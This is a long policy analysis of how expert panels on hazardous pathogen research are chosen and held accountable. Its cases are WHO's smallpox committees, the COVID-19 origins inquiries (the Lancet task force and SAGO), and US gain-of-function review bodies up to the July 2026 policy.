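Most members of the US biosecurity board had never worked on flu, so they relied on witnesses who had. WHO has tended to put specialists on the panel itself, as it did at its bird flu meeting in February 2012. On two subjects, complaints about such panels grew serious enough that WHO changed its approach. For smallpox, it appointed a second panel from outside the field to read the specialists' review. For the origins of COVID-19, it took open applications and asked the public to comment on the people it proposed.

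### The committee on live smallpox virus

Vaccination eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, but two laboratories still hold variola, the virus that causes it: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state research centre in Novosibirsk. WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, agreed in 1996 that the laboratories should destroy their stocks. In 1999 the Assembly let them keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. It also asked WHO's Director-General to appoint experts to establish what research, "if any", had to be done before the stocks were destroyed, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000).

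Those experts became the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR), which continued past the 2002 deadline and still operates. It oversees all research with the live virus, safety and security inspections at the two laboratories, and the distribution of variola DNA to other researchers. Scientists elsewhere can't repeat an experiment on live variola, so outsiders depend on the committee to tell them whether the work is necessary.

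WHO lists the committee's chair and 16 other members with their employers. The chair works for the UK's defence science laboratory. One member works at a German military institute of microbiology, and another used to direct a US biodefence centre. The committee oversees inspections of the two laboratories that hold the virus, and WHO also lists a representative from each, Vector's director general and the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch. Both take part as representatives, not as ordinary members.

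Inger Damon, an ordinary member, is a retired CDC division director. According to her biography in the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), she has also taken part in the US government's smallpox preparedness work. Clarissa Damaso is a virologist in Rio de Janeiro. WHO's *Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE)* records, for a different panel, that her institution receives research grants from several funders, including Tonix Pharmaceuticals, to study historical smallpox vaccines. WHO judged the grants financially insignificant and let her take part in full. That may well be right, but the variola committee's list doesn't show the grants, so a reader would have to look up another panel to learn about them.

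These ties are mostly unavoidable in a field where only two laboratories have the virus, but they became a political problem when the committee considered more adventurous research. At its 2004 meeting, the committee discussed genetically engineering variola and putting variola genes into related viruses, then referred its members' views to other WHO bodies for a final decision (WHO, 2004). Canada, the Netherlands, South Africa and China were among the countries that objected at the World Health Assembly. The Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, demanded an overhaul of the committee that would stop people from reviewing their own research proposals.

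The Assembly took up part of this complaint in 2007. According to the South-North Development Monitor, it ordered a review of the committee's membership, and of the advisers and observers at its meetings, to ensure geographical balance, more public health expertise and independence from conflicts of interest. The same resolution called for a major review of smallpox research in 2010 so that governments could agree on when to destroy the virus.

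### The outsiders' review of 2010

The variola committee organised the first half of that review itself, and so chose the first reviewers of its own programme. In November 2008 it decided that a group of scientists it endorsed would survey the published and unpublished research on live variola, according to WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010).

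WHO then added a second panel, the AGIES named in that title. According to a report by WHO's secretariat, the panel's members came from outside the variola field, and the Director-General began naming them in July 2010. WHO asked them to comment on the specialists' finished review. The ten members came from India, Oman, Brazil, China, Thailand, South Africa, Kenya, Australia, Germany and Canada, and none came from the two countries that hold the virus. The specialists worked on their text until October and AGIES met between September and November, so its members can have had the final version for only a few weeks.

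Both groups published their reports that December. CIDRAP News compared them, and they differ most on how much scientists still need the live virus:

| Subject | Specialists' review | AGIES |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccines | Tests against live variola, including in monkeys, would give more confidence | Related viruses such as monkeypox and cowpox are adequate substitutes in animals |
| Antiviral drugs | Only tests in monkeys infected with variola can show that a drug works | The case for live virus seems reasonable, at least for tests outside animals |
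| Diagnostic tests | Regulators might require live virus | Further development doesn't need live virus |
| Genome sequences | Nearly complete sequences exist for 48 samples | Public health needs no more of them |

AGIES agreed with the specialists that research on safer vaccines should continue. Its members were also worried that, as the specialists had pointed out, a laboratory could now build variola from its published genome. They wanted national policies on this and asked the US and Russia to report which pieces of variola DNA they had sent to which laboratories.

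The specialists and AGIES disagreed mainly about experiments on monkeys. Researchers cannot test smallpox drugs on patients because no one has the disease, so the specialists proposed infecting monkeys with variola and treating them. AGIES thought such experiments gave "highly artificial models and outcomes that do not resemble human disease" and that the only reason to pursue them was to satisfy regulators. It recommended that researchers and regulators agree on other tests and then prepare to destroy the stocks, keeping only a few strains for testing in the meantime.

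A specialist panel is likely to miss this kind of point. Researchers who have spent a decade trying to meet a regulator's demands tend to treat those demands as fixed, whereas the AGIES members had no experiments to defend and asked whether the rule made sense. But they lacked hands-on knowledge. They judged the research programme mainly from a summary by the people who ran it, and would have had trouble noticing if the summary had left out an awkward unpublished result. They were also confident that regulators could change their rules, which someone who had taken a drug through approval might have doubted.

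Later events give AGIES some support on the regulatory question, a check that is rarely possible for a hazard panel's judgment. According to WHO's report of the variola committee's October 2014 meeting, two antiviral drugs on their way to US registration needed no further animal research with live variola for the US regulator's review. Four years earlier, the specialists had written that only such animal research could show that these drugs worked. The support is limited because "further" leaves open how much the earlier monkey experiments had contributed.

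The gain from using outsiders seems larger than the loss here, mainly because AGIES did not replace the specialists. It worked from their technical review and partly accepted the review's argument on drugs. Without such a review, a panel of ten outsiders would have had to spend its few weeks learning virology.

AGIES had much less effect on the decision. In May 2011 the US Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, told reporters that WHO's own review had "concluded definitively that additional research is needed". In an open letter published by GMWatch that year, opponents of the stocks gave the opposite conclusion, that no compelling scientific reason remained to keep the virus. Sebelius's version fits the specialists' half of the review better, and the letter leaves out the regulatory reason and the testing of drugs. The Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions and put off the question of a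 destruction date for another three years, and the virus is still held in Atlanta and Novosibirsk.

### Peter Daszak and the Lancet task force

The zoologist Peter Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that received millions of dollars in federal grants to study viruses that might cause pandemics. It passed about $600,000 of this to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *Covid-19*, a BMJ news article by Thacker. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, one possible explanation was an accident at the institute or during its fieldwork. In late 2020 Daszak joined two inquiries into the origin of COVID-19.

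The first was a joint study by WHO and China. Its international members travelled to Wuhan in early 2021 to work with Chinese scientists, under terms WHO had negotiated with the Chinese government. Their report played down the possibility of a laboratory accident. The second was a task force of the Lancet COVID-19 Commission, which the medical journal had set up to improve the world's response to the pandemic. Daszak chaired the 12-member task force, and one of its two staff also worked for EcoHealth Alliance.

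Critics objected to both appointments because Daszak would be assessing a laboratory his organisation had funded. In the Lancet COVID-19 Commission's *Task Force Statement* (2020), the task force members promised to examine ten hypotheses from a neutral position. Two of these were that someone had engineered the virus in Wuhan and that someone had accidentally released it from a laboratory there. Testing the accidental-release hypothesis would mean looking at stored samples, safety violations and blood tests of laboratory staff. The statement also presented the members' network of collaborators in Chinese laboratories as an advantage. The network would have been an advantage for getting information if the collaborators had been willing to share it.

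Daszak had a bias as well as a conflict of interest, because he had taken a side on the origin of the virus. In February 2020 he had led a statement in the Lancet, with 27 signatories, that condemned "conspiracy theories" about a non-natural origin and declared no competing interests. *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for openness in public health, reported that emails the group had obtained showed he had drafted and organised the statement.

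He told the Washington Post in 2020 that he had no conflicts of interest. In June 2021, after the Lancet asked all 27 signatories to reconsider their declarations, he gave a much fuller one. Fox News quotes his statement that his pay came "solely in the form of salary from EcoHealth Alliance", and reports that neither he nor the organisation had taken money from the People's Republic of China. The Lancet's editors added that there might be "differences in opinion as to what constitutes a competing interest", according to Times Higher Education.

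He is right that EcoHealth Alliance paid the Wuhan institute, so the institute did not control his salary. But EcoHealth depended on US grants for this kind of research, and a finding that such research had started a pandemic would have threatened those grants and his reputation. Even if that large stake never affected his judgment, readers of the 2020 statement should have known about it.

Later that June the commission announced that Daszak had recused himself from its work on the virus's origins, in a notice that Republic World (2021) reproduces. The task force continued under Gerald Keusch of Boston University until September, when Jeffrey Sachs, the economist who chaired the commission, disbanded it. He told Science that five of its 12 members, including Keusch, had potential conflicts of interest because of direct or indirect ties to a Wuhan laboratory.

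Keusch disagreed, and in Science's *Fights over confidentiality pledge and conflicts of interest tore apart COVID-19 origin probe* (2021), he accused Sachs of doubting that the members would treat a laboratory origin fairly and of trying to influence how they worked. He said Sachs had demanded access to interviews with experts whom the task force had promised not to identify. He said "our mistake" was to think the group was independent of its sponsor.

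Both men had a point. Recusal could not resolve the conflicts of five of the 12 members, because they would have had to recuse themselves from the whole inquiry. But a panel has little independence if the authority that appointed it can demand confidential interviews and then dissolve it. Sachs had not named a conflict for the other seven members, so he could have replaced only the five. Instead, the commission assigned the report to its own secretariat, which would consult experts around the world.

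Sachs also had views of his own. *The COVID Lab-Leak Theory, Jeffrey Sachs, and Peter Daszak*, a later interview, recounts that he first believed in a natural origin and called the laboratory theory "reckless and dangerous". By May 2025 he was arguing for one particular scenario, and in *The Most Plausible Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, Haslam and Sachs (2025) alleged "fraud and concealment" by American officials and scientists. He may have changed his mind in response to evidence, but the change shows why a rule that covers only financial ties can't guarantee an impartial inquiry.

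### How WHO chose SAGO

WHO replaced its joint study with a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In its 2021 call for experts, WHO asked each applicant for a CV, a short letter and a signed declaration of interests, according to its application page. Members would serve in a personal capacity, and WHO told applicants not to use their employer's letterhead.

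About 700 people applied. WHO proposed 26 of them on 13 October and gave the public two weeks to comment. *Covid-19* (Thacker, 2021), a second BMJ article, reports that seven of the 26 had been on the international team in Wuhan. These seven would be reviewing their own earlier work, among other things.

In *Public comments on SAGO members* (2021), U.S. Right to Know quoted WHO's requirement that members be free of "any real, potential, or apparent conflicts of interest" and objected to Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a Thai virologist who was a subcontractor on an EcoHealth Alliance grant and had sat on the Lancet task force. She became a member anyway. WHO may have had good grounds, since a subcontract on bat viruses in Thailand is different from a stake in a Wuhan laboratory. But a grant from the organisation at the centre of the dispute is surely at least an apparent conflict, and it is hard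 to see how the rule as written allowed her to join.

Outsiders can't see how WHO handles an objection like this. When WHO published the proposed names, it promised to keep comments confidential. That protects a junior scientist who wants to report a senior one, but WHO could also keep its answer private. The notice listed the candidates' jobs and countries of origin but not their grants or declared interests, so U.S. Right to Know had to find the subcontract itself.

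Just after the comment period closed, WHO reopened applications for three days to attract people from ethics, the social sciences, biosafety and biosecurity, the South China Morning Post reported. Of the 23 members who eventually signed SAGO's main report, one is a biosafety inspector and another heads a biosafety centre, but none lists a post in ethics, anthropology or political science. Marion Koopmans, a Dutch virologist who had been on the Wuhan team, was among the 26 proposed members but not among the final 27, who included Damon from the variola committee.

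### The June 2025 report and the missing data

SAGO met 52 times, in closed plenary sessions and working groups, before publishing its assessment on 27 June 2025. The members considered four explanations:

- the virus spread to people from animals, directly from bats or through another species
- researchers caught it in the field or through an accident in a laboratory
- frozen goods brought it to Wuhan's markets
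- scientists engineered it, and it then escaped

The panel on COVID-19 origins concluded that the available scientific evidence best supported an animal origin. It found no new evidence that frozen goods had introduced the virus, and none that favoured engineering over natural evolution. It could not assess whether a laboratory accident with an unaltered virus had started the pandemic, so it neither accepted nor ruled out that explanation.

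SAGO asked for evidence that might have settled the origin of COVID-19 but did not receive it. According to WHO (2025), China did not share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. WHO had also requested health records of laboratory staff. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) states that SAGO had no original raw data "from any source". WHO had also asked the German and US governments for information, but SAGO still lacked some of what it needed when it finished its assessment.

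Of the 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019, about a third of those with recorded histories had a link to the Huanan seafood market, while 45% had no link to any market. Many of the patients also lived near Huanan, so the outbreak may have started there. But one early definition of a suspected case included a link to Huanan as a criterion, which made doctors more likely to find patients with that link. The missing data, such as sequences from more early patients, could help show whether the virus had been circulating elsewhere first.

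SAGO also had to rely on some results it could not check. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood samples taken from Wuhan donors before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus. SAGO's members could cite this as evidence against an earlier outbreak, but they could not examine the test results. Intelligence reports presented a similar problem because they often gave a view about the virus without the data behind it.

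An animal origin could therefore be "best supported" partly because its evidence is easier to obtain. Biologists can sample bats and publish viral genomes without the help of a Wuhan laboratory, but only that laboratory and the Chinese authorities can release its staff health records. An animal origin could also have more support because it is true, and the members had substantial evidence from the market.

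China's refusal to share data is weak evidence of a laboratory accident if the government would probably have refused whatever the origin. It withheld market data as well as laboratory records, and either could be embarrassing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would refuse 90% of the time if a laboratory accident had started the pandemic and 80% of the time if market animals had. Someone who had thought the two origins equally likely should then be only 53% confident of an accident after the refusal.

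Better selection could not have solved this problem. If WHO had chosen 27 people with no ties to virology or China, they would have lacked the same records. SAGO's members did say which records were missing and which conclusion depended on them, which makes their report more useful than one by a reviewer who never learns that a file exists.

### The members who did not sign

According to a footnote to the list of authors, three members asked for their names to be left off: Yungui Yang of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, Vladimir Dedkov of the Pasteur Institute in Russia and Sowath Ly of the Institut Pasteur du Cambodge. A fourth, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned on 13 June, two weeks before publication. The footnote gives no reasons. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that members had not agreed on everything, which was "to be expected", according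 to Global News.

SAGO's footnote lists four names but gives no arguments, so this should not be read as a vote of 23 to 4. Yang may have disagreed with the science, objected to the report's criticism of missing Chinese data or worried about his job. His institute is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had given SAGO a presentation. The official findings of the US biosecurity board did not name its six dissenters, but they still left outsiders a disagreement to investigate.

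The 23 signatories later summarised their work in Nature. *COVID's origins* repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin. On the day the report was published, Tedros instead emphasised that all hypotheses "must remain on the table". Commentators split in much the same way. The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent...* (2025) led with the support for an animal origin, while IPS (2025) reported wide criticism that the panel had broken no new ground. As with the smallpox review, each side could quote findings that suited it, but this time those findings were in a single report.

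In April 2026 WHO proposed 24 members for a second term. *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) lists eight people who signed the 2025 report and none of the four members who did not sign it. Wacharapluesadee is on the list again, as is Isabella Eckerle, another former member of the Lancet task force. WHO again allowed two weeks for confidential comments and published no declared interests with the names. It invited comments on "the two new individuals", although 16 of the 24 had not signed the earlier report.

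## US reviewers of enhanced pathogens: from an unnamed group to a named board

WHO published the names of the people it proposed, but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has never publicly named the members of the group that advised it on whether to fund experiments that could produce a pandemic virus. That group reviewed four projects. In a July 2026 policy, the White House promised a new review body whose members would be named and have no conflicts of interest. By early December the government had not announced any members.

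### How a project reached the reviewers

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Funding could resume after December 2017, when HHS adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is both highly virulent and capable of "wide and uncontrolled spread" (quoted in Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020, *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*). Such a pathogen is enhanced if researchers have made it more transmissible or more virulent.

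After ordinary peer reviewers found a proposal scientifically sound, the funding agency's staff decided whether it was likely to involve an enhanced pathogen. If they thought it was, they sent it to the department's review group with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for limiting the risks. The group considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It told the agency whether the work was acceptable, and the agency decided whether to fund it.

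The framework required ten kinds of expertise in the review: scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, the development of drugs and vaccines, law, ethics, public health preparedness, biodefence, public health policy and the federal rules on especially dangerous pathogens. It also called for the funding agency's perspective.

The weak point was the referral, because the review group saw only the projects that agency staff chose to send. Staff had to judge what a proposal could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce, which researchers themselves often can't predict. In 2023 the GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that staff would make this judgment consistently. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that other critics complained that the framework didn't cover research without government funding and that the evaluation happened largely in secret.

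### Four projects and what they reveal

ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, has published the group's whole record in *Research Reviews*. All four projects had passed NIH peer review. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which Fauci headed until the end of 2022, made the funding decisions.

| Year of referral | Project | Review group's advice | What NIAID did |
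|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu viruses | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable | Funded only the rest of the project |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable | Funded none of it |

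The two projects the group accepted were older than the framework. They passed peer review in 2013 and received grants, but the 2014 pause forced the researchers to spend the money on other work. The group found that no safer method would have worked as well and recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIAID wrote the changes into the terms of the grants.

The public first learned of these approvals in early 2019, when Science reported them. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, an extract from a Science report, the projects belonged to the same Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories that had started the 2011 controversy. Opponents then criticized the government in the Washington Post for not disclosing the approvals. HHS and NIH later published the two projects' names but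 not the reviews of their risks.

Two refusals in four cases are enough to reject the suspicion that the group routinely approved proposals. If it had approved 95% of them, it would have refused two or more out of four only about once in 70 times. But four cases allow only a very rough estimate of how strict the group was. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run refusal rate runs from 7% to 93%.

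Even that calculation treats the four projects as a fair sample, although agency staff chose them. Two projects in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024 could mean that such experiments are rare, that scientists stopped proposing them, or that staff set the threshold for referral too high. None of the three projects that ASPR identifies concerned coronaviruses, though Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that people still argue over whether the Wuhan laboratory's coronavirus experiments counted as gain-of-function research. The list of referrals isn't enough to determine whether the group should have reviewed more projects, because it leaves out the proposals that staff didn't refer.

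Both approvals came before the press coverage of 2019, and both refusals came during or after that year. Publicity may have made the reviewers more cautious, but the later proposals may also have been more dangerous, or it may have been easier to refuse a new project than one that had already waited four years for funding. Published reasons for the refusals would help distinguish these explanations, but ASPR gives none.

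ASPR doesn't give the title of the 2024 project, on the grounds that NIAID didn't fund it. It does identify the 2019 project, because NIAID funded the harmless part. So whether outsiders learn what the group refused depends on whether NIAID funded another part of the same proposal, not on the hazard.

NIAID followed the group's advice all four times. This is mildly reassuring because NIAID, as the funder, makes the final decision, but the group never advised against a project that NIAID had already started.

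### The argument over anonymous reviewers

The best reason for keeping the names secret is safety. Arguments about gain-of-function research became vicious during the pandemic, and Fauci needed bodyguards after receiving death threats. A civil servant who agrees to read a few proposals a year has not agreed to take on that risk. Foreign intelligence services could also use published names to identify people who had read proposals for especially dangerous virus research.

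Reviewers may also be more honest if the scientists they assess can't find out what they wrote. Specialists in a small field review one another's grants and papers, so a virologist who calls a colleague's experiment reckless may have her own proposal judged by him the following year. The proposals need some protection too, since a rival could copy an idea from an application that the government turned down, and a description of a refused experiment might itself be hazardous.

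Inglesby, who had opposed full publication of the bird flu papers in 2012, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on this research, objected that without a public description of the reviewers, nobody could tell whether HHS had followed its own rule about the ten fields. One official might have represented both law and ethics, or a field might have had no representative. Neither critic is neutral, but most of their argument doesn't depend on how risky the experiments are.

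They also worried about institutional conflicts of interest, meaning jobs at the funding agency or at its parent or sister agencies. They accepted that full independence might not be practical, but thought that most reviewers should have no such ties and that universities and nonprofit organisations were the best places to find these reviewers. A reader can't check whether most reviewers were free of such ties without knowing at least where they worked.

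They argued that the reasons for decisions on ordinary grant proposals can stay confidential, because if NIH turns down a good cancer study, the main loss is the study. But an experiment that might start an epidemic puts people outside the grant process at risk. They wanted HHS to publish its risk assessment and any dissenting views before funding such work, leaving out details that would harm the researchers' competitive position as long as this didn't hide the basis for its decision.

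In its 2023 review of federal oversight, NSABB also concluded that public trust depended on more transparency about the review process. Supporters of tighter rules mostly welcomed its proposals, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), though the biodefence specialist Gregory Koblentz wanted the White House to go further and create an independent agency.

The GAO asked for less than Inglesby and Lipsitch had. In 2023 it recommended that HHS tell the public about the composition and expertise of the people involved in the reviews and how they applied their criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) records that HHS had still not acted by December 2025. This was unusual, because by then HHS and other departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations on pathogen safety the GAO had made over a decade.

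The 2026 report found that HHS withheld from the public, as well as the names, how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and what precautions they took, though it shared this information with other parts of the government. Some HHS officials told the GAO they would support sharing general information. The GAO recommended publishing key information about the risk reviews, and HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, though it promised to work towards more transparency.

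Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science policy office, told the Senate that the wider set of US policies was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world (2024). She may well be right, since few countries have anything comparable. But outsiders could not tell from the group's four-project record whether it had been careful, and Undark reports that even the scientists under review found the system "slow, opaque, and restrictive".

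### Names without assignments

A compromise would be to publish the members' names but not who reviewed which project. NIH already does something like this for ordinary grants. NIAID thanks its peer reviewers in a yearly 33-page document, but applicants can't tell from it who read their application. NIH has also started to post the membership lists of local biosafety committees at universities, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, and since June 2025 it has expected those committees to publish their minutes. It is hard to see why the department's own reviewers couldn't be similarly open.

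This compromise would fully protect the proposals, since a list of names reveals nothing about an experiment. It would also mostly protect frank discussion, as long as the published reasons didn't identify who had made which argument. Lipsitch has asked for more. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* reports that he wanted the panelists' comments made public along with their names. Panelists would probably make blander comments if their names were attached, and outsiders could learn nearly as much from an unsigned account of the disagreement.

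The compromise does much less to protect reviewers from threats. Hiding assignments works for NIAID because its list is long. But if a panel has 15 members and gives each project to three of them, any one member has a one in five chance of having handled a particular project, and that uncertainty is unlikely to deter someone angry enough to send a death threat. If the whole panel discusses every project, hiding assignments offers no protection because every member is known to have taken part.

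HHS could reduce this danger without keeping every member anonymous. It could publish the list of members at the end of each year, as NIAID does, and let a member facing a specific threat stay anonymous if an inspector general had checked that person's qualifications and finances. Publishing only the members' fields, as the GAO's recommendation would allow, would be safer still, but readers couldn't look up the grants of someone identified only as "a university microbiologist".

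Hidden assignments also make recusal harder to check. If a member's laboratory collaborates with an applicant, outsiders need to know that she didn't review that application. The panel could publish who stepped aside from each project without naming the main reviewers. NSABB's minutes already include members' conflicts, so this would be a small change. Publishing members' names and recusals, but not their assignments, seems better than complete anonymity in every respect except safety, which the government can handle case by case.

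### The policy of July 2026

A policy of May 2024 replaced the P3CO framework and covered a wider range of research. Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. A year later President Trump ordered the White House science office to write a replacement within 120 days, and ordered a halt to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In September 2025, after that deadline had passed, Britschgi (2025) reported in Reason that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backtracking.

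The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* was released on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct one. Projects that only might have such a result count as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. A single Independent Third-Party Review Body reviews these projects and advises whether they fall outside the ban.

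This gives the new reviewers a different job. The P3CO reviewers could accept an experiment that enhanced a pathogen if they thought the benefits justified it. Both projects they accepted studied how bird flu might spread between mammals, and either might now fall under the ban before any reviewer could weigh its merits. However, a footnote allows for weighing a project's contribution to drugs and vaccines against its dangers, so deciding whether an experiment is banned isn't purely technical.

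Much will therefore depend on who interprets the definitions, because vague rules give a panel more discretion than clear ones, which it can use well or badly. Lipsitch thought officials' application of the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the categories are so broad that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

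The policy addresses the old weakness in referrals. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might be covered, and their institution must certify the statement. Each year the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements. If a university wrongly declared ten projects not covered, auditing the full 25% would have about a 94% chance of catching at least one of them. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit nothing and still comply.

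### Who may serve on the new body

The policy lists the fields that members must cover. It replaces the old "scientific research" with molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine, and adds cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security. It keeps biosafety, biosecurity and ethics but drops law as a separate field, although the board's work will involve interpreting definitions. Members may be officials or outside experts, in any proportion.

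The policy doesn't specify how many members the body has, how long they serve, who can dismiss them or whether they vote, all of which the history of NSABB suggests are important. It leaves the funding agencies and other departments to set up the body but doesn't identify the official who picks the members, so readers can't tell from the text whom to hold responsible for a lopsided panel.

The clause that matters most for trust requires the body to name its members, both officials and outside experts, and to confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It doesn't specify that the names will be public. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Science's report on the policy, the list will be public, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* promises a "public-facing" body. Publication is probably the intention,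 but an agency could give the names only to other agencies and claim to have met the requirement.

The clause also calls for confirmation that no conflicts exist, but not for disclosure of members' interests. A member's grants, shares and consulting work could stay private if someone judged that they posed no conflict. The body would apparently make that judgment about its own members, and the policy includes no outside check on it.

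### Can a small field supply members with no conflicts?

The policy doesn't define a conflict of interest for the review body, and whether the government can meet the rule depends heavily on the definition. If a conflict means a stake in the particular proposal under review, the government can meet the rule by having members step aside when a colleague or competitor applies. The policy uses this narrower standard for the committees that universities must set up to examine proposals first, whose members must have no conflicts "with research under their review".

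If any financial stake in pathogen research counts as a conflict, the government has far fewer reviewers to choose from. Most working microbiologists have federal grants or hope to get them, and a finding that a method is too dangerous may affect their own laboratories. The government could appoint retired scientists, researchers from neighbouring fields and people funded by foundations. WHO's outside reviewers of smallpox research did an adequate job in 2010, but they could rely on a technical review by the specialists. The new body will get its technical account from the applicant and the applicant's university, both of which want the grant.

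Experts without ties are even harder to find in drug and vaccine development, because most people in the field have worked for a company that sells such products or for a government programme that buys them. Another HHS panel, the National Biodefense Science Board, takes a more realistic approach. It reserves four of its 13 voting seats for the drug, biotechnology and device industries and four for academia, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*. Its members disclose their finances for an ethics clearance. The board can tolerate more conflicts because it gives general advice and doesn't judge individual grants, but it shows that HHS can recruit people with declared interests.

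Under the broadest definition of a conflict of interest, which Inglesby and Lipsitch used, employees of the funding agencies have one too. Yet the policy expects officials to serve on the panel. According to 虎嗅网, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. But an NIH official on the panel would be helping to review NIH's own grants. Appointing officials from agencies that don't fund pathogen research could avoid this problem, but the policy neither requires nor prevents this.

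The government can honestly promise that members have no stake in the project they are reviewing, but probably not that they have no stake in the field, if it also wants people who understand the experiments. A blanket claim of "no conflicts" gives whoever makes it a reason to define conflicts narrowly. Similarly, WHO's rule against even apparent conflicts didn't stop it from appointing a subcontractor on an EcoHealth Alliance grant. A published list of members' interests and recusals would be less impressive than a claim of "no conflicts", but readers could check it.

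### A contractor in the middle

ASPR intends to run the new review body, the ITPRB, through a federally funded research and development centre "to preserve the ITPRB's independence". The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) describes these centres as research institutions owned by the federal government and operated by contractors, including universities.

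This could improve on NSABB, where an NIH employee calls the meetings and prepares the agendas. If a contractor's staff arrange the witnesses and write the briefing papers, the funding agency loses its easiest way of influencing the result. But the contractor depends on the government for its contract, and if HHS sponsors the centre, the department that funds much of the research also pays the people who run the review of that research. ASPR has not identified the centre or its sponsor.

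The choice matters because some centres have interests of their own. The Battelle National Biodefense Institute, which had an employee on NSABB in 2012, has run a federal centre that does its own pathogen research. A centre that mainly analyses policy would have less to gain or lose from the verdicts.

Having a contractor set up the body could also weaken the public's rights, because officials might argue that the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover a body that no agency set up. The policy requires the body to write a charter "consistent with applicable law" but doesn't mention the Act, so outsiders won't know whether to expect minutes until they see the charter.

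### Advice, exceptions and the missing members

The university committee and the researcher first prepare a full assessment of a project's risks and benefits, along with a plan to keep the work within the rules. The funding agency passes these to the review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies may contribute information, but the policy doesn't require that reviewers be able to question the evidence behind it. Keim was troubled by the same limitation in the classified briefing in 2012.

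The body issues a "final recommendation", but the funding agency makes the decision. As with P3CO, the agency could in theory fund a project the reviewers had advised against. The policy doesn't require a senior official to sign off on such a decision, though Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted the NIH director or the Health Secretary to approve every project of this kind.

Agencies can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days, in a declared health or agricultural emergency or when research is critical to national security. They may do so only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. Weighing those benefits and risks is also much of the reviewers' job, so when they receive an urgent project, the agency will already have decided that the benefits are greater.

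The body must report publicly on its recommendations once a year, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory safety and security, confidential business information, sensitive information about individuals or legitimate intellectual property. Each exception has a sensible use, but together they could cover almost any sentence in a report on pathogen research. The policy sets no minimum content for the report, such as the number of projects, the reasons for the recommendations or any dissent.

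A yearly report also arrives too late for anyone to object before the work starts. It could still be useful if it named the projects instead of giving only totals. Readers could then search NIH's public database of the research it funds to see whether an agency had paid for something the reviewers advised against.

There is no public sign that any of this has begun, though the body may formally exist. The policy gave the agencies 90 days to set it up, so the deadline was 18 October 2026, or 26 October if counted from the policy's release on 28 July, as Science did. In early December, ASPR's page still described the body in the future tense, promised details "at a later date" and listed no members or reviews.

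The guidance that agencies must give universities also seems to be late. It was due in mid-November, according to CIDRAP, and in late November Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for it. However, the policy allows agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, and the longer period would run until mid-January 2027.

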